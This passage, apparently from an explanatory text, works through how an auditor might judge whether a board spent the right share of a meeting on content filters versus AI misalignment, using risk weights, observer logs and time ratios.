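If the first board moved 20 minutes from filters to misalignment, it would lose 3 units (30% of 10) and gain 0.6 (1% of 60). The second would lose 0.1 (1% of 10) and gain 6 (10% of 60). Misalignment has six times the weight of the filters, so the last 20 minutes on filters were well spent only if they were more than six times as likely to prevent the harm as another 20 minutes on misalignment.

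Nobody can know these chances exactly, but the auditor can estimate them roughly from the observer's log. The board probably talked for too long if the last new fact or proposal about the filters came 12 minutes into the hour, but probably not if useful points were still arriving after 55 minutes. The auditor should still read the parts of the log with no new points, because members may have been checking a calculation or confirming that they understood a condition.

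The weights could also be wrong, since members might learn during the discussion that the filters protect against something much worse than they had thought. Asking them for new weights afterwards wouldn't settle this, because people can take the time spent on a choice as a sign of its importance, as Sela and Berger found. It would be better to ask outsiders who had read the transcript but not attended the discussion.

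A ratio near 1 can also mislead, because a board could divide its time exactly according to the weights and still spend the whole meeting repeating the reports. An issue that nobody listed would have no weight and no discussion time, so it wouldn't appear in the table. Before the summer of 2026, a cybersecurity test accidentally connected to the internet might have been such an issue.
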